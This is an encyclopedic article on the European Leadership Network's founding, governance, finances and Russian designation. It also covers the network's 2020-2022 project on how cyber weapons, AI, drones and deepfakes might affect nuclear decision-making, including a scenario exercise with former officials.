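# The European Leadership Network: its founding, its organisation and its turn to emerging technology

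## How the network was founded, 2007 to 2013

The European Leadership Network (ELN) is a London-based charity with, by its own count, over 450 members, who are past, present and future European leaders working on security policy. Many are former ministers, generals and ambassadors. Its researchers write reports, arrange meetings and draft public statements, and its members contribute their names, experience and government contacts. The ELN began by working only on nuclear weapons and later took up other threats to European security.

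The network grew out of a campaign for nuclear disarmament that started in the United States in January 2007 and spread through Europe over the next three years. The founders are the main source for how this happened, but parts of their story can be checked against British public registers, a leaked American cable and notices from the time.

### The campaign for a world without nuclear weapons

On 4 January 2007 the Wall Street Journal published *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, an op-ed by four Americans who had helped run US defence policy during and after the Cold War: former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former secretary of defense William Perry, and Sam Nunn, former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. They argued that relying on deterrence, the threat of retaliation that had restrained Washington and Moscow, was becoming more dangerous and less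 effective (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2007). North Korea had just tested a bomb and Iran was enriching uranium. They warned that new nuclear states would lack the safeguards against accidents and unauthorised launches that the two superpowers had developed over the years, and that the threat of retaliation would not deter terrorists.

They asked the United States to adopt the abolition of nuclear weapons as a goal and listed measures governments could start at once. These included longer warning times for deployed weapons, cuts in every arsenal, the removal of short-range weapons designed for forward deployment, ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, and a halt to the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for bombs. They thought the measures would not look fair or urgent without the goal, and that nobody would believe in the goal unless governments took the measures.

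Little in the op-ed was new. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik twenty years earlier, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 already required disarmament. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons as of 1967 promised not to acquire them, and states that had them promised to give them up over time. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, often called the P5: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Its members meet every five years to review it. By 2007 many non-nuclear states doubted that the five intended to disarm. The op-ed carried weight because its signatories were senior figures from both American parties, none of whom would normally have been expected to join a peace movement. The ELN's founders later copied that model.

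Margaret Beckett, then British foreign secretary, answered the op-ed in Washington on 25 June 2007 in *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (Beckett 2007). She did not expect British cuts to sway Iran or North Korea, but she hoped to win over the moderate majority of states. They wanted the nuclear powers to do more, and their support would be needed to put pressure on those two countries. She doubted she would see abolition in her lifetime, and her government had decided only months before to keep its nuclear weapons beyond the 2020s. But she offered Britain as a "disarmament laboratory", a place to work out how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled a warhead without learning its secrets.

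Des Browne, the defence secretary, took the offer further on 5 February 2008 at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. In *Laying the Foundations for Multilateral Disarmament*, Browne (2008) proposed that Britain host a technical conference of the P5's nuclear laboratories on verification before the 2010 NPT review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that works to reduce the risk from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, treats both ministers' speeches as parts of one British government strategy.

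The campaign gained a US president's support on 5 April 2009, when Barack Obama committed the United States in Prague to seeking a world without nuclear weapons (Obama 2009, *Remarks of President Barack Obama (Excerpts)*). He said the goal might not be reached in his lifetime, and that the United States would keep a secure arsenal for as long as such weapons existed.

By then retired politicians in other countries were writing their own op-eds. The first European one listed in *High-level statements and reports supporting a nuclear-weapons-free world* (2015) had four British signatories and appeared in The Times in June 2008. Italians followed in July, and four Germans, including Helmut Schmidt and Hans-Dietrich Genscher, in January 2009. Poles, Norwegians, French and Dutch published theirs later that year, and four former prime ministers signed the Norwegian text. Belgians and Swedes followed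 in early 2010.

### From the Top Level Group to a European network

In Britain the campaign took the form of a standing group. Beckett called it "the genesis of the ELN" and described its origin in a November 2012 speech to the European Leadership Network (2012). She, the Conservative James Arbuthnot and the Liberal Democrat Menzies Campbell got their party leaders' approval, approached other parliamentarians and persuaded Browne, who had left the defence ministry, to lead them. Browne recalls telling them that nobody could chair such a group but that he would convene it. The Top Level Group of UK Parliamentarians for Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation launched on 29 October 2009. BASIC's *Top UK group backs nuclear disarmament*, a notice from the British American Security Information Council, puts the membership at sixteen, including almost all the senior foreign and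 defence ministers of the previous two decades and three former defence chiefs.

The month before the launch, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New UK Disarmament Group Seeks Unified European Voice* (2009), Browne said at an event in Washington that every country in Europe had its own "Gang of Four" but that they worked largely apart, and that he hoped to bring them together. In private, he gave American diplomats a more tactical reason for a European approach. US Embassy London's *Launch of Uk Top Level Group of Parliamentarians* (2009), a confidential cable that later leaked, records his view that France would not accept multilateral disarmament "without a European context" and might be wary of British leadership.

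Browne and Shatabhisha (Shata) Shetty then began writing to the European politicians who had signed the op-eds. "And, to our surprise, they were interested!" Shetty recalls in an anniversary interview, *The ELN at 10* (Browne and Shetty, 2021).

The ELN counts three founders: Browne, Shetty and Ian Kearns. Some accounts name only Browne and Kearns, although Shetty was at work before Kearns arrived. Browne had the standing of a recent defence secretary of a nuclear-armed state, and was joined by nearly everyone who had held such posts in Britain. Shetty was the Top Level Group's researcher, with an address at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. She helped to recruit the members and later became the ELN's deputy director. Kearns joined as first director to build up research and advocacy. According to the European Leadership Network, he had been acting director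 of the Institute for Public Policy Research, another London think tank, and deputy chair of its commission on national security under George Robertson, a former NATO secretary general, and Paddy Ashdown. He found the lack of a strong collective European voice "embarrassing".

### 2010 or 2011

The ELN dates its founding to 2011, but *The European Leadership Network*, an article published in the journal Cadmus in April 2011, gives June 2010. The two dates correspond to different events.

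The network first appeared in public on 13 April 2010, when forty European politicians, officers and diplomats issued a joint statement to coincide with a nuclear security summit in Washington. The Top Level Group's *Statement by European Statesmen Released to Coincide with Nuclear Summit* (2010) presented it as the start of a new European Leadership Network. On 16 June, Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, spoke in a parliamentary building in London at what the British government's notice, *Working towards a world without nuclear weapons* (2010), called the network's inaugural meeting. These events account for the date in Cadmus. Companies House's *Company Overview for EUROPEAN LEADERSHIP NETWORK (07521896)* gives 8 February 2011 as the date of incorporation, and the Charity Commission's *EUROPEAN LEADERSHIP NETWORK* entry lists Malcolm Rifkind, a former Conservative foreign and defence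 secretary, as a trustee from the same day. The ELN probably counts from 2011 because it became a legal body that year.

The company was first named the European Leadership Network for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Three weeks later, on 1 March 2011, it became the European Leadership Network for *Multilateral* Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a name already in use in 2010. The added word mattered in Britain because it distinguishes people who would disarm only in step with other nuclear powers from those who want the country to give up its weapons alone. Rifkind and Robertson had both insisted on the word at the launch of the Top Level Group. The company kept the longer name until July 2014.

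The registered names mention only nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation. Browne says that the title stood for these and a third purpose, the security of nuclear material, meaning the protection of plutonium and highly enriched uranium from theft. This third purpose appears in the Cadmus article and takes up much of the April 2010 statement.

### Sponsors and the European voice

Cadmus describes the network as the product of a partnership between the Top Level Group and RUSI. Browne and Shetty do not mention RUSI, but her address there in March 2010 fits the description. A Hewlett Foundation grant to RUSI also fits, though more loosely. The foundation's *Royal United Services Institute for Defence and Security Studies* (2010) records the grant as funding for workshops, parliamentary delegations and opinion pieces on nuclear weapons in European security, and does not mention the network.

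The American connection lasted longer. NTI calls itself the "founding sponsor" of the ELN and of its Asia-Pacific counterpart. It also coordinated the Nuclear Security Project, whose four principals had written the 2007 op-ed. They wrote three more articles for the Wall Street Journal, and Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2011) collected these articles. The leaderships of NTI and the ELN also overlapped. NTI's *2013 2014 Annual Report* lists Browne, Nunn and the former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov as NTI board members and as co-authors, with the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger, of a 2013 report on mutual security between Russia and the West.

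Having an American sponsor was slightly at odds with the founders' chief argument that Europeans should speak for themselves. Browne recalls that on visits to the United States, "I was constantly being told what Europe thought." American organisations would invite a few Europeans and take their opinions for the continent's. The main question at the time was whether to withdraw the roughly 200 American nuclear bombs stationed in Europe. Opponents of withdrawal in Washington said that the allies wanted the bombs to stay, and could cite their own conversations with Europeans.

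In response, Browne led a delegation to Washington in March 2010 with former ministers from Norway, the Czech Republic and Italy. According to Butcher and Shetty's *Report on Consultations* (2010), the delegation presented the views of "mainstream" European politics, favoured withdrawing the bombs to clear the way for talks with Russia, and denied that all the newer NATO members wanted to keep them. In 2009 the Top Level Group had promised an authoritative European voice in support of President Obama. Browne later said he wanted to expose Americans to the diversity of European opinion, but the early record supports this aim less well than the one stated in 2009.

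Shetty says that the founders did not want to define Europe by the borders of the EU or NATO. Russia was the other side in any argument about nuclear weapons in Europe. It took time to include Russians, however. The forty signatories in the European Leadership Network's *40 Influential European Figures Issue Statement on Nuclear Dangers* all came from EU or NATO countries. Sixteen were British and none was Russian. Seventeen had signed one of the national op-eds, so the op-eds, or the contacts behind them, had helped to recruit signatories. Browne speaks of recruiting the Russian op-ed writers too, but Ivanov and Yevgeny Primakov did not publish theirs in Izvestia until October 2010, after the inaugural meeting.

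### Signatures without consensus

The ELN takes no collective position and attributes each statement only to the people who sign it. A group of members and researchers works on a problem, reaches conclusions and drafts recommendations, and the staff then ask other members whether they want to support them. A member may sign a statement, use the argument in a speech, raise it with a minister or do nothing.

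Browne's reason is that consensus "reduces everything to the lowest common denominator". He applies the same rule when he chairs Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between former officials and experts from different countries that supplement or replace official diplomacy. He tells participants that no one will try to change their minds, and he believes he has changed more minds that way. Kearns cared more about speed, because an organisation moves slowly when everyone must approve every idea. He also thought most think tanks stopped once they had published a report, because they believed they had to choose between objective research and advocacy. The ELN would do both, on the view that politicians listen to advocacy only when the research behind it is sound.

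The arrangement lets people who disagree stay in one network, and it saves the staff months of bargaining over wording. But when forty people sign a statement, a reader cannot tell how many others declined. The research may also lose some independence, because the same office must find signatures for its conclusions. The founders do not say how they guard against that.

The network gained access to officials easily. Burt was one example in 2010, and according to the European Leadership Network, the speakers at a working meeting in London on 12 and 13 November 2012 included a Foreign Office director and the Finnish diplomat in charge of preparing a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Public attention was harder to get. Britské listy's *Českým médiím nepohodlní politici chtějí pokrok v jaderném odzbrojení* (2010) reported that the Czech print media had turned down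 the April 2010 statement because the Guardian had already published it online in English.

Results are even harder to credit to the network. The founders had feared that the NPT review of May 2010 would fail, as the 2005 review had. It did not fail, but Evans wrote in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* that its gains were negligible or very slight. The April statement had called for more states to ratify the test ban and for an end to the deadlock over a treaty on bomb material. In November 2012 Beckett told the members that eight major states still had to ratify the test ban and that negotiations on the bomb-material treaty had not begun.

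Former ministers know what a government can do and whom to ask, and they can speak more freely than their successors, but they can no longer make the decisions themselves. The first item on Beckett's own list of progress since 2007, for example, was a series of P5 conferences in London, Paris and Washington that followed from the offer Browne had made in Geneva while he still ran the defence ministry. Browne himself said in 2021 that the ELN must not remain mostly a network of "people who used to be something", and should find people who will later hold office and work with them before they do.

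## Directors, members, legal form and money, 2013 to 2026

At the end of 2013 the ELN extended its work from nuclear weapons to European security in general, and in July 2014 it removed disarmament from its registered name. Its *About* page lists the new subjects as loss of cohesion between states, peoples and institutions, unintended war, new military technologies, and the absence of dialogue and arms control. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and a study of the danger of unintended war soon brought the ELN far more press coverage than its early statements had.

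### Counting close military encounters

*Dangerous Brinkmanship* (Frear, Kulesa and Kearns, 2014), published on 10 November 2014, described almost 40 incidents from the previous eight months between Russian forces and those of NATO and its partners. Aircraft had violated national airspace, fighters had taken off at short notice to meet them, and ships had come dangerously close at sea. Some Russian aircraft had flown simulated attacks. The researchers concluded that such incidents had become more intense and serious since the annexation.

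They graded the incidents as "near-routine", "serious" or "high-risk". Serious incidents were more aggressive or unusually provocative and carried a higher risk of escalation, while high-risk ones came closest to causing deaths or a military confrontation. DW's *Russia and West in 'dangerous brinkmanship'* (2014) reported three high-risk incidents and eleven serious ones, out of a total of 45. The Independent's *Full list of incidents involving Russian military and Nato since March 2014* (2014) gave a total of 39, and The Copenhagen Post's *Independent report SAS near collision tops Russian aggression list* (2014) gave 40. On any of these counts, roughly two thirds of the incidents were near-routine.

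The incident that drew most attention involved a Scandinavian airliner with 132 passengers. In early March 2014, just after leaving Copenhagen for Rome, its pilots saw a Russian spy plane in their path and steered around it. Kearns, then the ELN's director, explained in MPR News' *Russia and the West* (2014) that the Russian crew had switched off their transponder, which reports an aircraft's position to air traffic controllers. The researchers also rated the apparent kidnapping of an Estonian intelligence officer in September as high-risk. In June, armed Russian aircraft flew towards the Danish island of Bornholm and turned away at the last stage of what looked like a mock attack. The researchers rated this event one step lower, as serious.

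The grades depended on judgement. In March 2015 the European Leadership Network's *Russia – West Dangerous Brinkmanship Continues* added 27 incidents and classed two as serious. One of the two was another near-collision with an SAS plane, so it ranked lower than the near-collision of the year before. The details of the two flights may justify the difference, but comparing only the number of high-risk incidents in each period would not show it.

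Russian analysts were more critical of the study than the Western press was. Alexander Yermakov (2014), of a Moscow research institute, called it "inherently biased" and wrote of the "allegedly increasing intensity" of Russian air missions. His complaint has some basis, since the incidents that newspapers repeated were Russian actions near Western territory. But it does not address the study's narrower point that a crew flying without a transponder through a busy air corridor could accidentally kill a planeload of people. The encounters continued, and after Russia began its air operations in Syria in autumn 2015, the Arms Control Association's *Avoiding War in Europe* described them as spreading from the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Atlantic to the Middle East.

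### Directors

Kearns stepped down in July 2016, and NTI announced that the ELN had chosen Sir Adam Thomson to replace him. Kearns joined the board that December and served until February 2024.

Thomson directed the ELN from November 2016 to December 2024 and was the first career diplomat to do so. He came directly from his post as Britain's permanent representative to NATO, the last in a 38-year diplomatic career. According to the ELN's *Adam Thomson*, he had also served in Moscow, been high commissioner to Pakistan, and worked from 1989 to 1991 as the Soviet analyst for the committee that assesses intelligence for the British government.

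Thomson announced his departure five months ahead. In *A personal note from the Director of the ELN*, Thomson (2024) invited applications from European security practitioners who could work in London or Berlin, and expected the new director to start early in 2025. Jane Kinninmont, the director of policy and impact, then served briefly as acting director. UNA-UK (2025), a charity that promotes the work of the United Nations, already referred to her acting directorship in the past tense when it named her as its chief executive from mid-June 2025. She has remained a senior associate fellow of the ELN.

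It is unclear who became permanent director in 2025 or who holds the post now. The charity register lists trustees but not staff. Posts by the European Leadership Network show that Oliver Meier was its policy and research director by March 2025.

### Board, offices and networks

The network became European before its board did. According to Companies House records, the company's only directors for its first four and a half years were Browne, Rifkind and Campbell, British parliamentarians from different parties. In September 2015 they brought in Tarja Cronberg from Finland, the retired Italian ambassador Stefano Stefanini, the French diplomat Pierre Vimont, the Labour peer David Triesman and an American financier, Gerard Griffin. Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, and Federica Mogherini, the EU's former foreign policy chief, joined in 2020, though Mogherini left after twenty months.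 None of the fourteen people who sat on the board between 2011 and 2025 was Russian.

Eleven trustees, including Shetty, now govern the ELN, and Browne still chairs the board. The newest are Sir Graham Stacey and Karin von Hippel, whose appointments the Charity Commission dates to 10 February 2026. Von Hippel spent nearly six years at the US State Department and then led RUSI from 2015 to 2024. The ELN had already welcomed her to its executive board in August 2025.

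This board sets the organisation's direction and takes the major decisions. Its members also help to raise money from companies and philanthropists, according to the European Leadership Network's *People* page. A separate advisory board, with members from across the Euro-Atlantic area, advises on research and introduces the staff to decision-makers in its members' countries. The staff work in London, at 8 St James's Square, and in Berlin.

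Most of the ELN's better-known names belong to its senior network of political, military, diplomatic, civil society and business leaders. According to the European Leadership Network's *Senior Network* page, they need only support dialogue, whatever their other political opinions. The Younger Generation Leaders Network on Euro-Atlantic Security (YGLN) is for younger people. An ELN member of staff manages it, but several organisations have paid for it. An undated list from Thomson's years as director, the European Leadership Network's *Sponsors*, includes NTI, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation and the Russian International Affairs Council, which had published Yermakov's attack on the military encounters study. Another network, New European Voices on Existential Risk, brings newer specialists into the field. Together with the YGLN, it partly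 meets Browne's wish for members who have yet to hold office.

### What charity status changed

The ELN registered as a charity on 10 June 2024. It remained the company founded in 2011, with amended articles, but now had to serve charitable purposes and report to the Charity Commission as well as Companies House. It can also reclaim tax on donations from British taxpayers, because the tax authority recognises it for Gift Aid, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance European Leadership Network* entry.

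Its purposes are education and research on Europe's political, security, defence, economic and energy problems, and the resolution of conflicts. Only one clause concerns nuclear weapons, and it covers compliance with the international law of non-proliferation under the NPT. The word "disarmament", which was prominent in the company's first names, does not appear.

The governing document also requires that all activities "shall be balanced" and that the organisation keep its commitment to impartiality. The European Leadership Network reproduces the rest of the charitable purposes on its website but omits this condition, which may be the most demanding part of the text for a body that both researches and campaigns.

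### The accounts

Registration also made the ELN's income public. Its earlier company accounts gave assets, debts and staff numbers but no turnover.

The Charity Commission reports that the ELN had income of £1,267,560 and spending of £1,120,447 in the financial year ending on 28 February 2025. An earlier version of the entry shows zero for both because the ELN had not yet filed its accounts. That version lists the charity's reporting as 23 days overdue, which dates it to January 2026. The ELN filed the accounts on 25 February 2026, 59 days late.

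These accounts cover only nine months. Endole, a service that summarises company filings, records that the ELN extended its previous accounting period to 31 May 2024 and then shortened the next one to end in February 2025. Scaled up to twelve months, the income would be about £1.7 million, although grants rarely arrive evenly.

All of the income came from donations and grants. The charity spent £975,140 on its charitable work and £145,310 on raising funds. It had fifteen employees, one of whom earned between £90,000 and £100,000.

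The ELN's balance sheet was weaker than one would expect from its income. At the end of February 2023 the company owned about £299,000 more than it owed. Fifteen months later it owed £395,960 more than it owned, and its cash had fallen by 74 per cent to about £105,000, while its staff had grown from 12 to 14. A surplus of £147,113 over the next nine months reduced the shortfall to about £249,000. The ELN therefore had no reserves to replace a lost grant, though the shortfall need not mean unpaid bills, because a charity's liabilities can include grants received for work still to be done.

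Thomson's claim that the ELN tripled its income and staff under his leadership can be only partly checked against these figures. The accounts to May 2024 record 14 employees, so tripling would imply a staff of about five in 2016, which is plausible for a young think tank. There is no published income figure for 2016. Large new grants from 2018 onwards make strong growth likely, but they do not show that income tripled.

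### Who has paid

By 2015 the ELN had support from the Hewlett Foundation, two British trusts (the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and the Polden-Puckham Charitable Foundation) and the Ploughshares Fund, which finances work on nuclear risk, as well as from NTI. Among American foundations, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the MacArthur Foundation have the fullest public records. Both list grants by date, and MacArthur also gives amounts.

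| Funder | Start and length | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Corporation | March 2015 to June 2026, five grants in succession | Not listed | Relations between Russia and the West |
| Carnegie Corporation | March 2023, 12 months | Not listed | Talks among experts from Ukraine and the Security Council's five permanent members |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2018, two years | $800,000 | General operations |
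| MacArthur Foundation | 2018, seven months | $46,500 | European expertise on the Iran nuclear deal |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2019, five months | $33,100 | Study of a decade of P5 meetings |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2020, two years | $700,000 | General operations |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2022, two and a half years | $250,000 | New people and ideas on nuclear issues |

MacArthur's five grants total $1,829,600. More than four fifths of that was for general operations, which covers salaries and rent and is the hardest funding for charities to replace. MacArthur's last general grant was due to end in 2022, and the ELN's net assets fell in the accounting year that began the following March. The timing suggests a connection, but the figures do not establish one. MacArthur's final project grant has also expired and the foundation lists none after it, so its support appears to have ended. The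 last Carnegie grant on record was due to end in June 2026.

The German Federal Foreign Office and the US State Department have also funded ELN projects. In the nine months to February 2025 the ELN received £386,096 in three government grants, about 30 per cent of its income, but the register does not name the governments. It therefore does not show whether the US government was still a funder in that period or has given money since.

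### Funding and independence

The ELN describes itself as independent and non-partisan. Its main safeguard is its rule against taking collective positions, which the ELN's *The power of diverse networks* (2025) applies to research as well as signed statements. A foundation or ministry therefore cannot buy an official ELN position. The range of funders and the charity's legal duty to be impartial also help protect its independence.

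It is still unclear from this who chooses the subjects. Carnegie paid for work on Russia and the West for eleven years, and the subject remains one of the ELN's three core programmes, beside arms control and new technologies. In 2018 MacArthur funded recommendations on how to save the benefits of the Iran nuclear deal after the United States had withdrawn, which assumed that they were worth saving. The founders often shared their funders' views, so the grants may have let them do work they already wanted to do. But a researcher who concluded that the Iran deal should be abandoned, or that talking to Moscow was pointless, would have been a poor fit for these grants.

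Government money raises a different problem, because the ELN tries to influence ministries that help fund it, often through people who used to run them. There is no public evidence that a funder has changed any of the ELN's conclusions. If the ELN published a list of its grants, with amounts and purposes, outsiders could judge this better than they can from the total in the charity register.

### "Undesirable" in Russia

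On 25 March 2025, Russia's Prosecutor General's Office alleged in *NATO-funded European Leadership Network has been declared undesirable* (2025) that NATO, the British and Finnish foreign ministries and Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation supported the ELN. It accused the network of promoting NATO's expansion and an "anti-Russian agenda", and of supporting the crimes of "Ukrainian neo-Nazis". As evidence, it cited material on the ELN's website that described Russia's war in Ukraine as an invasion.

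Parts of the statement are inaccurate or selective. It calls the founder "a former British diplomat", which describes Thomson, who arrived five years after the founding. It describes the YGLN as a means of gathering information and names the Carnegie Endowment and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation among its backers, but omits the Russian International Affairs Council, which was on the same list of sponsors. The charge of hostility to Russia also fits poorly with Thomson's writing. Two months later he and Stephen Evans, a former NATO official, urged the alliance to aim for "managed co-existence" with Moscow.

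The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP, 2025), which had received the same label on 20 March, put the number of organisations on the list at 207. Designation bars an organisation from working in Russia and exposes people who take part in its activities to punishment. According to *Legislation on undesirable organisations and foreign agents*, from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), the penalties come from the Code of Administrative Offences and Article 284.1 of the Criminal Code, under which a repeat offender can go to prison.

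The Russian members were therefore in more danger than the staff in London and Berlin. On 26 March, one day after the announcement, the European Leadership Network suspended the membership of Russian citizens based in Russia. The suspension did not cover Russians living elsewhere, but it removed the people best placed to explain opinion in Moscow. As recently as 2024 the ELN had consulted Russian experts online about how their country guards against the accidental use of nuclear weapons, and had brought Russians into talks with Ukrainians, Turks, Americans and other Europeans.

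The network kept its programme on Russia. Five days before the designation, it had advertised for a senior fellow on relations between Russia and the West, and by July 2025 Alexander Graef had taken the job. Any expert in Russia who took part in his work now risked prosecution.

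## New technologies enter the nuclear programme, 2020 to 2022

In 2020 the ELN started a project, Nuclear and New Technologies, on how cyber weapons, artificial intelligence (AI), drones and other recent inventions might affect a decision to use nuclear weapons. In Browne and Shetty's anniversary interview, Browne recalled that the network's earlier talks with Russians about nuclear weapons tended to widen to missiles and conventional forces, because the Russians saw their nuclear arsenal as a counterweight to NATO's conventional superiority. If Moscow reasons this way, new conventional weapons can hold up disarmament as much as new warheads can.

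Kearns had stepped down as director five years before the same interview, in which he said he was "very pleased" to see the ELN take up technology. He wanted the network to treat technology as both a threat and a chance to do things differently.

Some disarmament campaigners doubted the value of such work. *Emerging technologies and nuclear weapon risks*, a briefing from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), argues that it is not enough to reduce the risk that new technologies add when the existing risk is unacceptable. Sauer (2024) pointed out in *The Potentially Revolutionary Impact of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* that both sides of the disarmament debate can use new technologies to support their case. Governments may want nuclear weapons as a defence against these technologies, while critics can say that the technologies make a nuclear arsenal more dangerous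 to keep. The ELN hoped to help governments make progress towards disarmament while preserving strategic stability, broadly the condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first.

### Several technologies at once

Officials usually call the new technologies "emerging and disruptive technologies". On its *Nuclear and New Technologies* page, the European Leadership Network (ELN) uses its own term, "technological complexity", for the combined effect of many technologies, all changing quickly at once, on a nuclear decision. Most earlier studies examined one technology each, but a leader in a crisis would have to deal with them together.

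Suppose that a country's early-warning centre reports incoming missiles during a conventional war. Officers would normally compare the satellite data with radar, but technicians found an intruder in the warning network that morning, so nobody can be sure that either feed is genuine, and checking takes time. The missiles are hypersonic gliders, which fly lower than ballistic missiles and can turn. Radar picks them up late, and the officers cannot tell where they will land or whether they carry nuclear warheads. An automated system, which the defence ministry bought to save minutes, rates a nuclear attack as likely, but it uses the same feeds that the intruder may have altered. A study of cyberattacks alone would probably advise the leader to wait and check the data, while a study of fast missiles alone might recommend quicker analysis by machine, and the leader cannot do both.

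The ELN divided the project into four strands and gave much of the work to partners. The German Federal Foreign Office, the Heinrich Böll Foundation and three of the ELN's regular American backers funded the project. One strand reviewed the literature, another presented scenarios to experienced officials, a third looked for methods of handling many technologies at once, and the last dealt with arms control.

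### What the literature said

The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory led the review. Livermore designs American nuclear weapons, so it was an unusual partner for a network with roots in a disarmament campaign. But the center had been holding workshops on these technologies for a decade.

Roberts (2021) introduced the project's bibliography in *Multi-Domain Complexity and Strategic Stability in Peacetime, Crisis, and War*. It lists about 75 English-language items available by the end of 2020. Andrew Futter of the University of Leicester, a partner in the project, had catalogued nearly 300. The compilers favoured studies of technologies in combination and thought one or two items enough for each argument, so the list presents the arguments without showing how many experts hold each one.

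Brad Roberts, the center's director, sorted those arguments in a companion paper and found that they often contradicted each other. Some writers expected better sensors and more accurate weapons to make a surprise attack on an enemy's nuclear forces more tempting. Others thought these forces would become harder to destroy, or that nobody could attack in space or cyberspace without suffering serious retaliation. Some feared a conventional war would turn nuclear because nuclear and conventional forces share satellites and communications, while others hoped a wider choice of non-nuclear responses would make nuclear use less likely.

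In *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability*, Roberts (2021) also objected to the loose use of "disruptive". Many authors assumed that new technologies were dangerous without explaining how or why. He pointed out that all new technologies disrupt things, usually for better as well as for worse.

The review left out Russian and Chinese writing, a serious gap in a study of competition between the United States, Russia and China. *Emerging and disruptive technologies, nuclear risk, and strategic stability* (Su and Yuan, 2022) later covered Chinese publications for the ELN.

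Three Livermore researchers, Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022), then tried to analyse the combinations. *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* followed a regional war through five decisions: whether to send nuclear signals, whether to use a nuclear weapon in a limited way, how to answer an enemy's limited use, whether to widen the attacks, and whether to begin all-out nuclear war. For each decision, the researchers asked how technology might change what leaders knew, how long they had to deliberate and how well they controlled their forces, and whether it would make restraint or escalation look more attractive.

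They found that the same combination could push leaders towards nuclear use at one point and towards restraint at another. It might also be unavailable later in the war, because fighting destroys some systems and others work only once. Their study also limits what the ELN's idea can explain. They wrote that leaders rarely decide on technological grounds alone, and that fear, humiliation or a wish for revenge may count for more.

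### The scenario exercise

On 15 January 2021 the ELN presented a worst-case scenario to a panel of senior practitioners over Zoom. The Oracle Partnership, a consultancy that tries to spot political and technological change early, had prepared the technological part. According to Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey (2021) in *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity*, the consultancy searched the world's patent databases and collected product launches and promotional material from the previous five years. It used AI tools to analyse trends in drones, space threats, cyber threats, deepfakes, AI and quantum technology, and considered how these might interact. The organisers then turned the results into a nuclear crisis scenario. The paper does not explain how the software ranked the trends or how much of the scenario people added themselves.

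The panellists had to imagine advising a nuclear-armed, Western-style democracy under attack from an autocratic nuclear state. In one version, an unknown group causes a satellite collision, and the debris (or the chain of further collisions) deprives several powers of much of their capability in space. These powers send up untested drones to replace the lost sensors and communications. So much information arrives that leaders need AI to sort it, but malware corrupts the AI. The drones lose contact with their operators, act on their own and may already be fighting each other. When the leaders try to speak to the enemy's head of government, several convincing deepfakes of that person appear, and by the end people can no longer keep up with events.

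The ELN's project page says the panel had 20 former high-level practitioners, including NATO secretaries general, chiefs of staff and a former Supreme Allied Commander Europe. The workshop report names nine, including Curtis Scaparrotti, the former supreme commander; Giampaolo Di Paola, a former Italian defence minister and chairman of NATO's Military Committee; Franklin Miller, who handled defence policy in George W. Bush's White House; and John Gower, who had been responsible for nuclear policy on Britain's defence staff. The list includes no former secretary general, and it gives only think-tank posts for three of the nine, including Andrey Kortunov, head of the Russian International Affairs Council. None of the nine had been a president or prime minister, the people who would normally take the final decision.

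The panel thought that the new technologies would add uncertainty and shorten the time for decisions, and that decision-makers did not understand them well enough. Some members thought nuclear weapons were more likely to be used through misinterpretation or miscalculation, probably after a conventional war had escalated, than in a deliberate strategic attack. They worried especially about short-range and low-yield weapons, which may be harder to protect from the effects of the new technologies. The report suggested that if governments could not protect these weapons, they might have to consider other ways of removing the risk altogether. This was one of the few points where the project came close to the ELN's original subject.

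The panel was cautious about changing how nuclear decisions are made and strongly wanted to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person, not a machine, must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Its own scenario showed a weakness in that principle, because a president may keep sole authority to fire while every fact on the screen comes from software that nobody can check in time. The panel accepted that unaided people could never match the speed of machines in a cyberattack. It wanted leaders to practise with the technologies before a crisis and to have reliable ways of talking to each other during one, such as the proposed communications system CATALINK.

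The ELN later overstated the result when it wrote that the exercise had "validated assumptions" about technological complexity. The organisers had written a story in which technology overwhelmed the leaders, so it is not surprising that the panel thought it could. Patents and advertisements show what companies hope to sell, which may differ from what armed forces will use, and they cannot show how likely such a chain of failures is. Kubiak and colleagues mention no comparison with the same crisis without the new technologies and do not record what the panellists would have ordered.

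A single session would be weak evidence. RUSI's *Wargaming Insights from UK PONI-Dstl Event for Early Career Professionals* describes three teams that started from the same nuclear scenario and each reached a different outcome. The US National Academies warn that leaders' judgements about nuclear terrorism are prone to bias and groupthink, and that using only a few experts narrows the range of outcomes considered. Both problems could affect a small panel of former officials.

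The exercise was more useful for finding questions, which was its stated purpose. Separate studies of satellites, drones and deepfakes could easily miss how one failure led to the next.

In September 2021 the ELN worked with the Oracle Partnership, BASIC and the Heinrich Böll Foundation to hold a similar discussion for younger experts. The participants raised many of the same worries, including false information, attacks that nobody could attribute, and miscalculation. According to the ELN's *Emerging & disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons decision making* (2021), they also listed culture, public pressure at home, and people not knowing whether they were in or out of the loop. They warned against assuming that everybody wants to reduce risks, since a government may raise them on purpose to frighten an opponent. Their remedies included training a more diverse group of decision-makers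 and making private companies aware of what their inventions could do.

The ELN attributed the younger group's different outlook partly to its distance from past nuclear decisions. The second published summary gives more attention to society and politics than the first, but the two summaries cannot show that age or experience caused the difference.

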